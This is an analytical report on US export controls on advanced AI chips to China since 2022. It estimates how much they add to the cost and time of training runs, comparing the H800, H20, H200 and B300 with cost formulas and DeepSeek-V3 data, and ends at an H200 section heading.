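# How much advanced-chip export controls add to the cost and time of AI training in restricted states

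## United States chip controls on China since 2022 and the chips they cover

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the processors used to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sets the performance threshold above which a chip needs an export licence. It has changed this threshold several times, and has mostly reviewed licence applications for chips above it with a presumption of denial. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also limited which American chips its companies may import.

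Chinese developers have kept training models under the controls. A developer without the best chips can still finish a training run by using a larger number of slower chips or running them for longer, so the controls mainly add cost and time. How much they add depends on which chips a buyer in China can get at a given date and how far those chips fall short of the best.

### Chips, FLOP and servers

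An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes data. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplying and adding grids of numbers, and much of it can be done at the same time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this work, with thousands of small calculating units running in parallel. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which draw images for video games. The American company Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company.

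Engineers count the work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do in a second, which depends on how many bits it uses to write each number. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit format, and half as many in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format.

Even at full FP8 speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore split a run across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results many times a second. If the links between them, called the interconnect, are slow, the chips sit idle. Manufacturers usually sell AI chips in servers of eight, with very fast links within each server and slower network connections between servers. Chips also sit idle when they cannot read data from their own memory quickly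 enough, so buyers consider memory bandwidth as well as computing speed.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. If that pace holds, buyers restricted by a fixed legal limit on chip speed will fall another factor of two behind about every 17 months.

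### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came out on 7 October 2022, and its chip provisions took effect two weeks later. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had both an interconnect of 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions, and a performance score of 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so that using a shorter number format does not raise the score. A score of 4,800 equals 600 trillion operations a second in FP8. The H100 scores about 15,800.

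The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one of them. It sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but an interconnect cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. They could legally buy it for about a year.

The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the new rule dropped the interconnect limit around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. In its place came three criteria: the performance score, the "performance density" (the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres), and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could simply use in larger numbers. The thresholds, which Export Compliance Daily set out at the time, form two tiers:

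- The upper tier takes in any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier takes in chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and ended sales of the H800. It set a presumption of denial for export licences to Macau and every state in "Country Group D:5", the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. The same presumption applied to companies with a headquarters or parent company in one of those places when they ordered chips for delivery elsewhere.

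Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just below the new thresholds. It performs 296 trillion FP8 operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 against a threshold of 3.2. The rule no longer limited interconnect speed and had never limited memory, so the H20 matched the H100's interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second and had faster memory. Chinese buyers could lawfully get the H20 in 2024, but it had only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed.

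### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports by requiring a licence. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. At the end of July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and over the following weeks officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy it. Since then, the chips available to Chinese developers have depended on Chinese policy as well as American rules.

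In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200. This chip is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it is about six and a half times as fast as the H20. The Bureau put the change into a rule on 13 January 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes it as a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips, with conditions on volume and end use and a 25 per cent tariff. Chips are eligible for review if they score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The older H100 and H800 also qualify, but Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, including the B300, does not because it exceeds both limits by a wide margin.

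According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), Washington approved the sale of almost 900,000 chips in half a year. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The Chinese government had begun to license imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

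### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on the same chip in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for other customers cannot switch them to Chinese customers without a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos to users are exempt.

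*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined performance score of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, which would need a little over two years at full speed in FP8 to complete 10^26 FLOP. A provider can therefore serve small training runs without a licence, but cannot complete a large one in a useful time. A customer could try to split the work across unrelated providers, and Tang and Tran warn that limits of this type encourage such splitting. Splitting works less well for a single training run than for other work, because chips in separate data centres exchange results slowly.

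Providers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so rents and supply in December 2026 do not yet fully reflect the rule. The same document adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion too high, with an exception for American-owned companies. It also narrows the ways chip designers from restricted countries can have advanced processors made at foreign factories, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

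### What is legally on sale in December 2026

The table compares six chips. The speeds and bandwidths for Nvidia's chips are the company's published maximums without "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros. Those for the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, are approximate. Interconnect bandwidths are totals for both directions.

| Chip | FP8 speed (trillion operations a second) | Interconnect (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Legal status in China, December 2026 |
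|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 900 | 3.35 | Barred from October 2022; open to case-by-case US licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 400 | 3.35 | Sold freely until the October 2023 rule; open to case-by-case US licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 900 | 4.0 | US licence needed since April 2025; Chinese officials discourage purchases |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case US licence and Chinese import approval both needed; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
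| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Barred: US presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no FP8 mode; about 780 in FP16 | about 780 | 3.2 | On sale; no import needed |

The H200 is the best American chip that a Chinese company can lawfully buy, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China, at least for now. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, that it was no longer shipping them, and that its forecast included none. The halt covers both the H200 and the H20, which are Hopper chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reported her remarks, noted that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

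AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there have already cleared the American controls. Any cost or delay that mainland developers face because they lack those chips results from Chinese industrial policy, and an estimate that attributed it to the American controls would overstate their effect. The controls also do not rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP for a company that has received 10,000 H200s, which could complete one in about 58 days at full speed, or in several months at the speeds reached in real training.

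The table also shows why the gap between Chinese and American buyers depends on how performance is measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing H200 sales cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios appear to compare the B300 with the H20 and then with the H200 on the Bureau's score, which counts the B300's very high speed in a 4-bit format. In FP8 the same gaps are about 15 and 2.3. On either measure, the move from the H20 to the H200 helped lawful Chinese buyers far more than any other change since 2022, for as long as the chips arrived.

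### The routes that remain

The controls leave a Chinese developer five ways of getting computing power:

- It can buy lawfully, which since 2022 has meant weakened or older American chips such as the H800, the H20 and the H200.
- It can pay for smuggled chips, which leave other countries in breach of American rules and then change hands on a Chinese grey market where the resale itself is legal.
- It can rent time on chips that belong to someone else, in a data centre inside China or abroad.
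- It can buy Chinese-made chips, of which Huawei's Ascend line is the best known.
- It can go on using chips that it bought before a restriction took effect, because the rules govern exports and transfers and do not switch off machines already running in China.

A change in one route shifts demand to or from the others. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting would push some companies towards owning hardware, and so towards smugglers, while a generous supply of H200s would reduce demand for rented chips. A price observed on any route therefore applies only under the rules in force at the time.

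## How to calculate the premium on a training run of fixed size

To measure what the controls add to the cost of training, hold the size of the run fixed and compare the bills of a restricted and an unrestricted buyer:

cost premium = (cost in the restricted state ÷ cost for an unrestricted buyer) − 1

Both costs have to be for the same number of FLOP at the same date. A run that costs $150 million in China and $100 million elsewhere has a premium of 50 per cent. The premium is based on the full cost of the computing, whoever pays it, so a Chinese government subsidy would lower the developer's bill without changing the premium.

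### Premium and markup

News reports usually give the markup instead of the premium. The markup is the price of a chip or server in China divided by its price elsewhere, and it raises only the part of the bill it applies to. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the hardware and energy costs of 41 models that were among the largest of their time. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. With those shares, a buyer who pays one and a half times the normal price for chips, and the normal price for everything else, pays a premium of 22 per cent. If the seller charges the same markup on whole servers, the premium is about 37 per cent.

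A premium can also arise without a markup. A developer who pays the normal price for slower chips needs more of them to do the same work, along with more servers, cables, switches and electricity.

The premium on a training run is also larger than the premium on developing a model. Cottier and colleagues studied the full cost of developing four models, including experiments and failed attempts, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of it. If staff cost the same, a 45 per cent premium on computing would therefore add roughly 23 to 32 per cent to the cost of developing a similar model.

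### The reference run

The number of hours that a run takes follows from its size and the speed of the servers:

server-hours = FLOP ÷ (server speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Server speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum in FLOP per second, the same performance measure used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the run achieves. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

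The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) lists an eight-chip B300 server at 36 petaFLOP (36 thousand trillion operations) a second in FP8. For a run of 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, the formula gives about 2.2 million server-hours, which 1,000 such servers would complete in about 92 days. At IFP's median cloud rent of $41.24 per server-hour, the run costs $91 million.

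The 35 per cent utilisation is an assumption. It looks low because it is measured against the chip's maximum FP8 speed, and developers still did most of their training in 16-bit formats in 2025, according to IFP. Chips run at half speed in FP16, so a run entirely in FP16 that reached 70 per cent of the chip's maximum FP16 speed would count as 35 per cent utilisation. If utilisation were 50 per cent instead, the training run would cost $64 million.

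Rents have risen considerably since then. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reported a B300 price of $7.19 per chip-hour on 24 November 2026, from Liquid Compute's index. At that price, the reference run's roughly 17.6 million chip-hours cost $127 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a B300 price of $10.85 for 28 November, which would raise the cost to $191 million. Liquid Compute's index may run a little low, since its late November 2025 figure of $4.55 was 12 per cent below IFP's median for about the same time. But it covers more than 200 data-centre companies and has a reading from a year earlier, so $127 million is the better figure for the reference run at current prices.

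A developer that owns its servers would pay less than either. Cottier and colleagues charge a run only for the value the hardware loses during the run, at a rate that leaves a chip worth about 72 per cent of its price after a year. They found that estimates based on cloud rents were about twice as high on average. IFP estimates that a B300 server costs $530,000. With networking added, such a server loses about $24 of value an hour, and the reference run costs about $59 million including electricity. That figure excludes the building, its staff and the interest on any loan, which a cloud company has to recover through its rents.

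### IFP's method

Comparing rents is a quick way to estimate a premium. An H200 server performs 16 petaFLOP a second and rented for $22.58 an hour in IFP's data. At the same utilisation, the reference run needs almost 5 million H200 server-hours, which cost $112 million, 23 per cent more than the run costs on B300s.

IFP went further and split the cost of a B300 cluster into servers (71 per cent), networking between servers (19 per cent) and energy (10 per cent). It took the shares from the work of Cottier and colleagues and scaled each one separately:

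relative cost = 0.71 × (server price per unit of speed) + 0.19 × (number of chips needed) + 0.10 × (energy per FLOP)

Each term in brackets is a ratio to the B300, so a B300 cluster has a relative cost of 1. For the H200 the ratios are:

- Servers: $22.58 for 16 petaFLOP a second against $41.24 for 36 is 1.23 times the price per unit of speed. Multiplied by 0.71, that is 0.87.
- Networking: matching the speed of one B300 takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200s. Multiplied by 0.19, that is 0.43.
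- Energy: an H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and a B300 server up to 15.1, so the H200 uses 1.52 times the energy per FLOP. Multiplied by 0.10, that is 0.15.

The total is about 1.45, a premium of 45 per cent, which IFP rounds to 50. The total excludes the tariff on H200s sold to China under US licence.

IFP had used the same method two months earlier for the B30A, a half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China and that President Trump refused to let it export. The B30A would reportedly have cost $22,500 against $53,000 for a B300. That is 42 per cent of the price for half the speed, or about 15 per cent less per unit of speed. But the other parts of a server cost nearly the same whichever chip goes into it, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put a B30A server at 55 per cent of the price of a B300 server. A buyer would have needed two for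 each B300 server, so servers would have cost 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. In total, the run would have cost 1.24 times as much, which IFP reported as about 20 per cent extra, even though the chip itself was cheaper per unit of speed.

The December report also gives figures for three other servers. The table applies the formula to all of them. The A100 and V100 have no FP8 mode, so their speeds are for FP16.

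| Chip | Server price per unit of speed | Chips needed | Energy per FLOP | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| B30A | 1.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| H200 | 1.23 | 2.25 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| A100 | 1.92 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| V100 | 3.28 | 36 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has the same FP8 speed as the B300 and a lower rent, so an unrestricted buyer who trained in FP8 could have saved about 11 per cent by using it instead. Measured against the B200, the H200's premium is 63 per cent. The B300 is still the more useful baseline, because it is Nvidia's top Blackwell chip and there are more published prices for it.

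### How much the assumptions matter

IFP describes its numbers as high-level estimates. Four of its assumptions affect the H200 result: that rental prices can stand in for purchase prices, that networking costs the same for every chip, that utilisation is equal, and that B300s train in FP8.

**Rents and purchase prices.** IFP treats the ratio between two servers' rents as the ratio between their purchase prices. Cloud rents usually also cover electricity and at least some networking. If IFP's figures do, its formula counts part of those costs twice, and the 23 per cent premium from a simple comparison of rents is closer to the truth. Using purchase prices gives a higher premium. IFP's October report cites prices of $400,000 to $500,000 for an H200 server in May 2025 and estimates $530,000 for a B300 server. With those prices in the formula, the H200's premium is between 79 and 109 per cent.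 These figures deserve less weight than the rents, because the H200 prices were half a year older and IFP estimated the B300 server's price by multiplying the price of a single chip by ten. They do show that a developer who has to buy new H200s, and cannot rent used ones, may face a premium well above 50 per cent.

**Networking.** The formula uses the same networking cost per chip, whatever the chip's speed. This is plainly wrong for the V100, because networking would make up two-thirds of the cluster's cost, and nobody would buy a network fit for B300s to connect chips with a thirty-sixth of their speed. The error is smaller for the H200. If networking cost scaled with chip speed, the H200's premium would fall from 45 to about 22 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because a slower chip can use a slower connection but still needs its own cable and switch port.

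The 19 per cent share for networking is uncertain because Cottier and colleagues took it from the design of one H100 cluster and applied it to every model they studied. One expert they consulted gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent for clusters of the older A100. If networking were 10 per cent and servers 80 per cent, the H200's premium would be 36 per cent.

A difference in utilisation changes all three parts of the cost. If an H200 cluster reached 30 per cent utilisation and a B300 cluster reached 35, the premium would rise from 45 to 70 per cent. If the H200 cluster reached 40 per cent instead, the premium would fall to 27 per cent. Assuming equal utilisation is reasonable for Nvidia's chips. An H200 has about a third more memory bandwidth per unit of speed than a B300, so it should not spend more time waiting for data. Industry experts told IFP that the slower links between groups of H200s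 might matter for training clusters of well over 100,000 chips, but that developers can generally arrange the work to avoid the problem. The reference run needs far fewer chips. Assuming equal utilisation is much less safe for chips with different software.

The B300 can also calculate in FP4, a 4-bit format, at three times its FP8 speed, but the H200 cannot use FP4. If a developer could train a model entirely in FP4 at the same utilisation, the B300 run would cost a third as much, about $30 million at late-2025 rents. The H200 run would cost the same as before, or 4.4 times as much as the B300 run, a premium of about 340 per cent. IFP similarly estimates that an H200 cluster would have 20 per cent of the price-performance of a B300 cluster.

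Most of that premium would come from cheaper training elsewhere, while the Chinese developer paid the same. The premium would be smaller if only part of the arithmetic moved to FP4. With half of it in FP4, the B300 run would take two-thirds as long as it would without FP4, and the H200's premium would be about 118 per cent.

In December 2025 IFP's industry sources said that no company was yet using the B300's extra FP4 speed for training. OpenAI had trained its GPT-OSS model partly in 4-bit numbers, but some of the calculations needed more bits, so they had to run on the chip's FP8 circuits. Nvidia had trained a model in its own FP4 format without much loss of quality, but the model had only 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. New number formats have taken three or four years to spread, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that IFP cites. If FP4 follows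 the same pattern, it will not be common in large training runs until about 2028. An estimate for 2026 should therefore start from the FP8 figure, though the premium could rise quickly after that as FP4 spreads.

### Why the baseline moves

The denominator of the premium is the price that unrestricted buyers pay, which rose steeply in 2026. On Liquid Compute's index, the price of a B300 rose 58 per cent, from $4.55 per chip-hour in November 2025 to $7.19 a year later. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents in general rose during the year even as the price of using AI models fell. Nvidia's Colette Kress linked the two on the company's November earnings call, arguing that cheaper models attract more use, which takes more chips.

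An out-of-date baseline can distort the premium badly. If a Chinese developer paid $150 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP in November 2026, the premium would be 18 per cent over the reference run at that month's price. It would seem to be 87 per cent over the price a year earlier, $80 million, but most of the difference would come from a worldwide rise in rents unrelated to export controls.

The type of contract also affects the comparison. The spot rent of a B200 rose 28 per cent between May and November 2026, while the price of a 24-month contract rose only 14 per cent, according to data from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data reported in December by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (*11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*). Comparing a Chinese spot price with an American long-term contract would mix the effect of the controls with that of the contract type.

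Rents for different chips also rise at different rates, which changes the H200's premium even for a buyer who pays no markup. Suppose that networking and energy cost the same as in 2025. If H200 rents had risen by the same 58 per cent as the B300's, the premium would have fallen from 45 to 39 per cent, because networking and energy, where the H200 is at its greatest disadvantage, would be a smaller part of the bill. If H200 rents had doubled, the premium would be 65 per cent. The lower premium looks more likely, though the evidence is mixed. 王 and 谭 (2026), in *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, report Kress as saying that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips such as the H200 at up to twice the original price. But that figure is the top of a range and comes from the company that sells the chips, and Silicon Data found that rents for the older H100 and A100 had risen much less than those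 for the B200.

The controls can change the baseline, which is the rent that unrestricted buyers pay. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told The Business Times that November's new rule on chip exports to the region was hurting Asian data centres that had expected to serve Chinese customers, and that they were trying to sell the spare capacity to American buyers. B300 rents fell 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November. By Jain's account, prices had begun to fall in October, before the rule came out, so it cannot explain the whole drop. But if capacity does shift to unrestricted buyers, their rents fall, and the premium rises even if buyers in China pay the same as before.

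The B300 is also no longer Nvidia's newest chip. Its successor, Vera Rubin, brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, according to 王 and 谭. If Rubin is cheaper per FLOP, as new generations usually are, a premium measured against the B300 will understate the cost gap between Chinese developers and the best-equipped American ones.

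## Weakened and older chips sold legally: the H800, H20 and H200

Nvidia has legally sold several weakened or older chips in China since 2022, including the A800, a version of the older A100 with slower links. The three others that matter most for the cost of large training runs are the H800, which had slower links to other chips, the H20, which does arithmetic slowly, and the H200, a full-speed chip from an older generation. The H800 probably added less than 30 per cent to the cost of a training run, while a run on H20s costs about five times as much as the same run on B300s.

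### The H800 and its slower links

The H800 matches the H100's computing speed, but its NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, is less than half as fast. This doesn't affect a job that fits on one chip, but it can slow the training of a large model, which has to be divided among many chips.

The amount of traffic between chips depends on how the developer divides the model. A neural network works in layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine their partial results before any can start on the next. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a few whole layers and passes on only the finished output. Pipelines need much less traffic, but chips sit idle while they wait for work from earlier groups.

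The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and a later paper by its engineers, Zhao, Deng and colleagues' *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), describe in unusual detail how the company coped with the slow links. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of them sit in sub-networks called experts, 256 per layer, and each token (a short piece of text) passes through only eight of these plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic but adds traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips. DeepSeek found that moving tokens between servers would take about as long as the computation itself.

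The company took several measures against this:

- It avoided tensor parallelism during training, because the H800's links made it inefficient, and relied on a pipeline.
- It wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data through the pipeline from both ends at once, so that a chip can compute for one stream while the other stream's data is in transit. The chips have to hold two copies of the model's parameters.
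- It changed the model to suit the hardware. DeepSeek put the experts in eight groups of 32, with one group on each server, and allowed a token to visit at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once for each server it visits, and NVLink then delivers it to the right chips inside. Without this rule a token might have to go to eight servers.
- It set aside up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 to manage traffic instead of training the model.
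- It did most of the arithmetic in FP8 and also sent tokens to the experts in that format, which halved that part of the traffic compared with 16 bits. In tests on smaller models, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25 per cent of its 16-bit value.

An H800 draws about as much power as an H100 and needs the same kind of server, so at equal prices its premium comes almost entirely from lower utilisation. Zhao and colleagues measured about 385 trillion useful operations a second per chip, which is 39 per cent of the chip's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, or 19.5 per cent in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8).

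Neither paper compares this with a run on H100s, but the measurements allow a rough upper estimate. An H800 has 132 processing blocks, so setting aside 20 of them loses 15 per cent of its computing capacity. Idle gaps in the pipeline took 2.06 seconds of each 19.93-second training step, or 10 per cent. If H100s would have avoided both losses entirely, the run took about 31 per cent longer and cost about 31 per cent more than it would have on H100s. The true figure is probably well below that, because H100 clusters also have idle gaps and have to manage traffic between servers, where the H800 was no slower.

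DeepSeek's measured utilisation of 19.5 per cent suggests that the 35 per cent assumed for the reference run is optimistic. At DeepSeek's rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP on B300s would cost about $163 million at late-2025 rents instead of $91 million. The premium stays the same if utilisation is equally low in restricted and unrestricted states.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final stage, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

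This is the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments to choose the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff, often a large part of the cost of developing a model. The $2 rate is itself an assumption, so the total does not show what H800s cost in China. A developer who had to buy the cluster would need far more money up front. At $25,000 a chip, a typical price for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million, excluding servers and networking.

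The run was also small compared with the reference run. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it took about 250 billion FLOP per token, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-seventh of the reference run. At the same efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would take 72 million H800-hours, or four years on 2,048 chips. The DeepSeek-V3 run is therefore good evidence that the H800's slow links were manageable on a cluster of about 2,000 chips, but weaker evidence about clusters ten times that size.

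### The H20: fast memory and slow arithmetic

Unlike the H800, which it replaced, the H20 has links as fast as the H100's, but it does only 296 trillion FP8 operations a second against the H100's 1,979 trillion. It also has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and about a fifth more memory bandwidth.

This combination suits inference, which means running a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read back a stored record of the whole conversation so far, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Somala (2025), in *Ban the H20*, puts typical utilisation of computing capacity at about 10 per cent when a model is generating text and 30 to 50 per cent in training. An H20 can therefore generate text about 20 per cent faster than an H100, even though it has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed. In training, the chip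 has the whole text in advance and can process it in parallel, so computing speed is usually the limit and most of the H20's memory bandwidth goes unused.

**The price of an H20 for training.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 ban, including a rush of orders shortly before it. Their combined speed equalled about 220,000 H100s, so China paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In April 2025 IFP put the price of a single H20 at about $12,000, which gives a similar figure of about $80,000, since it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100.

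Epoch AI lists an alleged smuggling case involving about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million at the manufacturer's price, or $25,000 each, and two other H100 cases on its list work out to the same price. Compared with that price, Chinese companies that bought H20s for training paid about 3.3 times as much for the same FP8 speed, even though the chips came from the same manufacturer and carried no smuggler's markup.

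**The price of an H20 cluster.** The chips are only part of the cost. IFP's formula, applied to the H20, gives:

- Servers: IFP prices a B300 server at $530,000 and the eight chips in it at $53,000 each, which leaves $106,000 for the rest of the machine. If the rest of an H20 server costs the same, the server costs about $202,000 and performs 2.4 petaFLOP a second. That is 5.8 times the B300's price per unit of speed, and multiplying by the 0.71 share for servers gives 4.1.
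- Networking: matching one B300 takes 4,500 ÷ 296 = 15.2 H20s. Multiplied by 0.19, that is 2.9.
- Energy: an H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H200 up to 700. Adjusting the power of an H200 server for that difference gives about 7.8 kilowatts for an H20 server, or 7.9 times the B300's energy per FLOP. Multiplied by 0.10, that is 0.8.

The total is 7.8, a premium of 680 per cent. The networking term alone implies that an H20 cluster's network costs almost three times as much as an entire B300 cluster. That is far too high because, as with the V100, the formula assumes that connecting a slow chip costs as much as connecting a B300. At IFP's prices, that is about $17,700 per chip, more than the price of the H20 itself.

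Zhao and colleagues estimate that the switches and links in DeepSeek's network cost about $4,390 for each chip connected. If connecting an H20 costs the same, the networking term falls to 0.7. If networking cost scaled exactly with speed, the term would fall to 0.19, the same as for the B300.

| Networking cost for H20s | Servers | Networking | Energy | Relative cost (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
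| Same per chip as for the B300 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| $4,390 per chip | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to speed | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The middle row is the most realistic and gives a premium of about 460 per cent, although the $4,390 figure may leave out the network cards in each server. Most of the premium comes from the servers, so it does not depend much on the network. It does depend on the $106,000 for the rest of the server, and could fall to around 300 per cent if a simpler machine would do for such slow chips.

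The H100 is a fairer comparison for the H20 than the B300 is, because Chinese companies bought the H20 mainly in 2024 and early 2025, when their American competitors were still training mostly on H100s. With the same $106,000 for the rest of the machine, an H100 server cost about $306,000. An H20 server cost 4.4 times as much per unit of speed, so it was a very expensive way to train even before Blackwell chips were common.

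Finishing the reference run in 92 days, as 1,000 B300 servers do, would take about 122,000 H20s. The H20 chips alone would cost about $1.5 billion, compared with $424 million for the B300s.

A cluster of that size would also have broken a separate American rule, which bars exports of these chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 200 petaFLOP a second in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed and fit comfortably in that space. At 35 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need about 11 years for the reference run. A Chinese company therefore could not legally use H20s for a large training run in a normal data centre, even though Nvidia could legally sell them.

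Some companies may have done so anyway. IFP suspects the Chinese internet company Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. Tencent mentions H20s in its published code, and IFP estimates that training the model on a cluster small enough to comply would have taken four to nine months. The evidence is circumstantial, because Tencent mentions H20s only in instructions for fine-tuning, a short stage of further training on a finished model, and has not disclosed how long the main run took.

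The premium is much smaller, and may disappear, when a model generates text during development. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training rewards the good ones. Developers also use models to write new training data. An H20 cost $12,000 and generated text 20 per cent faster than an H100, so its chip cost per unit of text was about 40 per cent of the H100's. A company with both H20s and H800s could generate text on the H20s and keep the H800s for training.

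DeepSeek's methods reduce this advantage. Its models compress the record of the conversation to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Somala points out that with much less to read from memory, short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic speed, where the H100 is far ahead.

### The H200: terms, deliveries and prices

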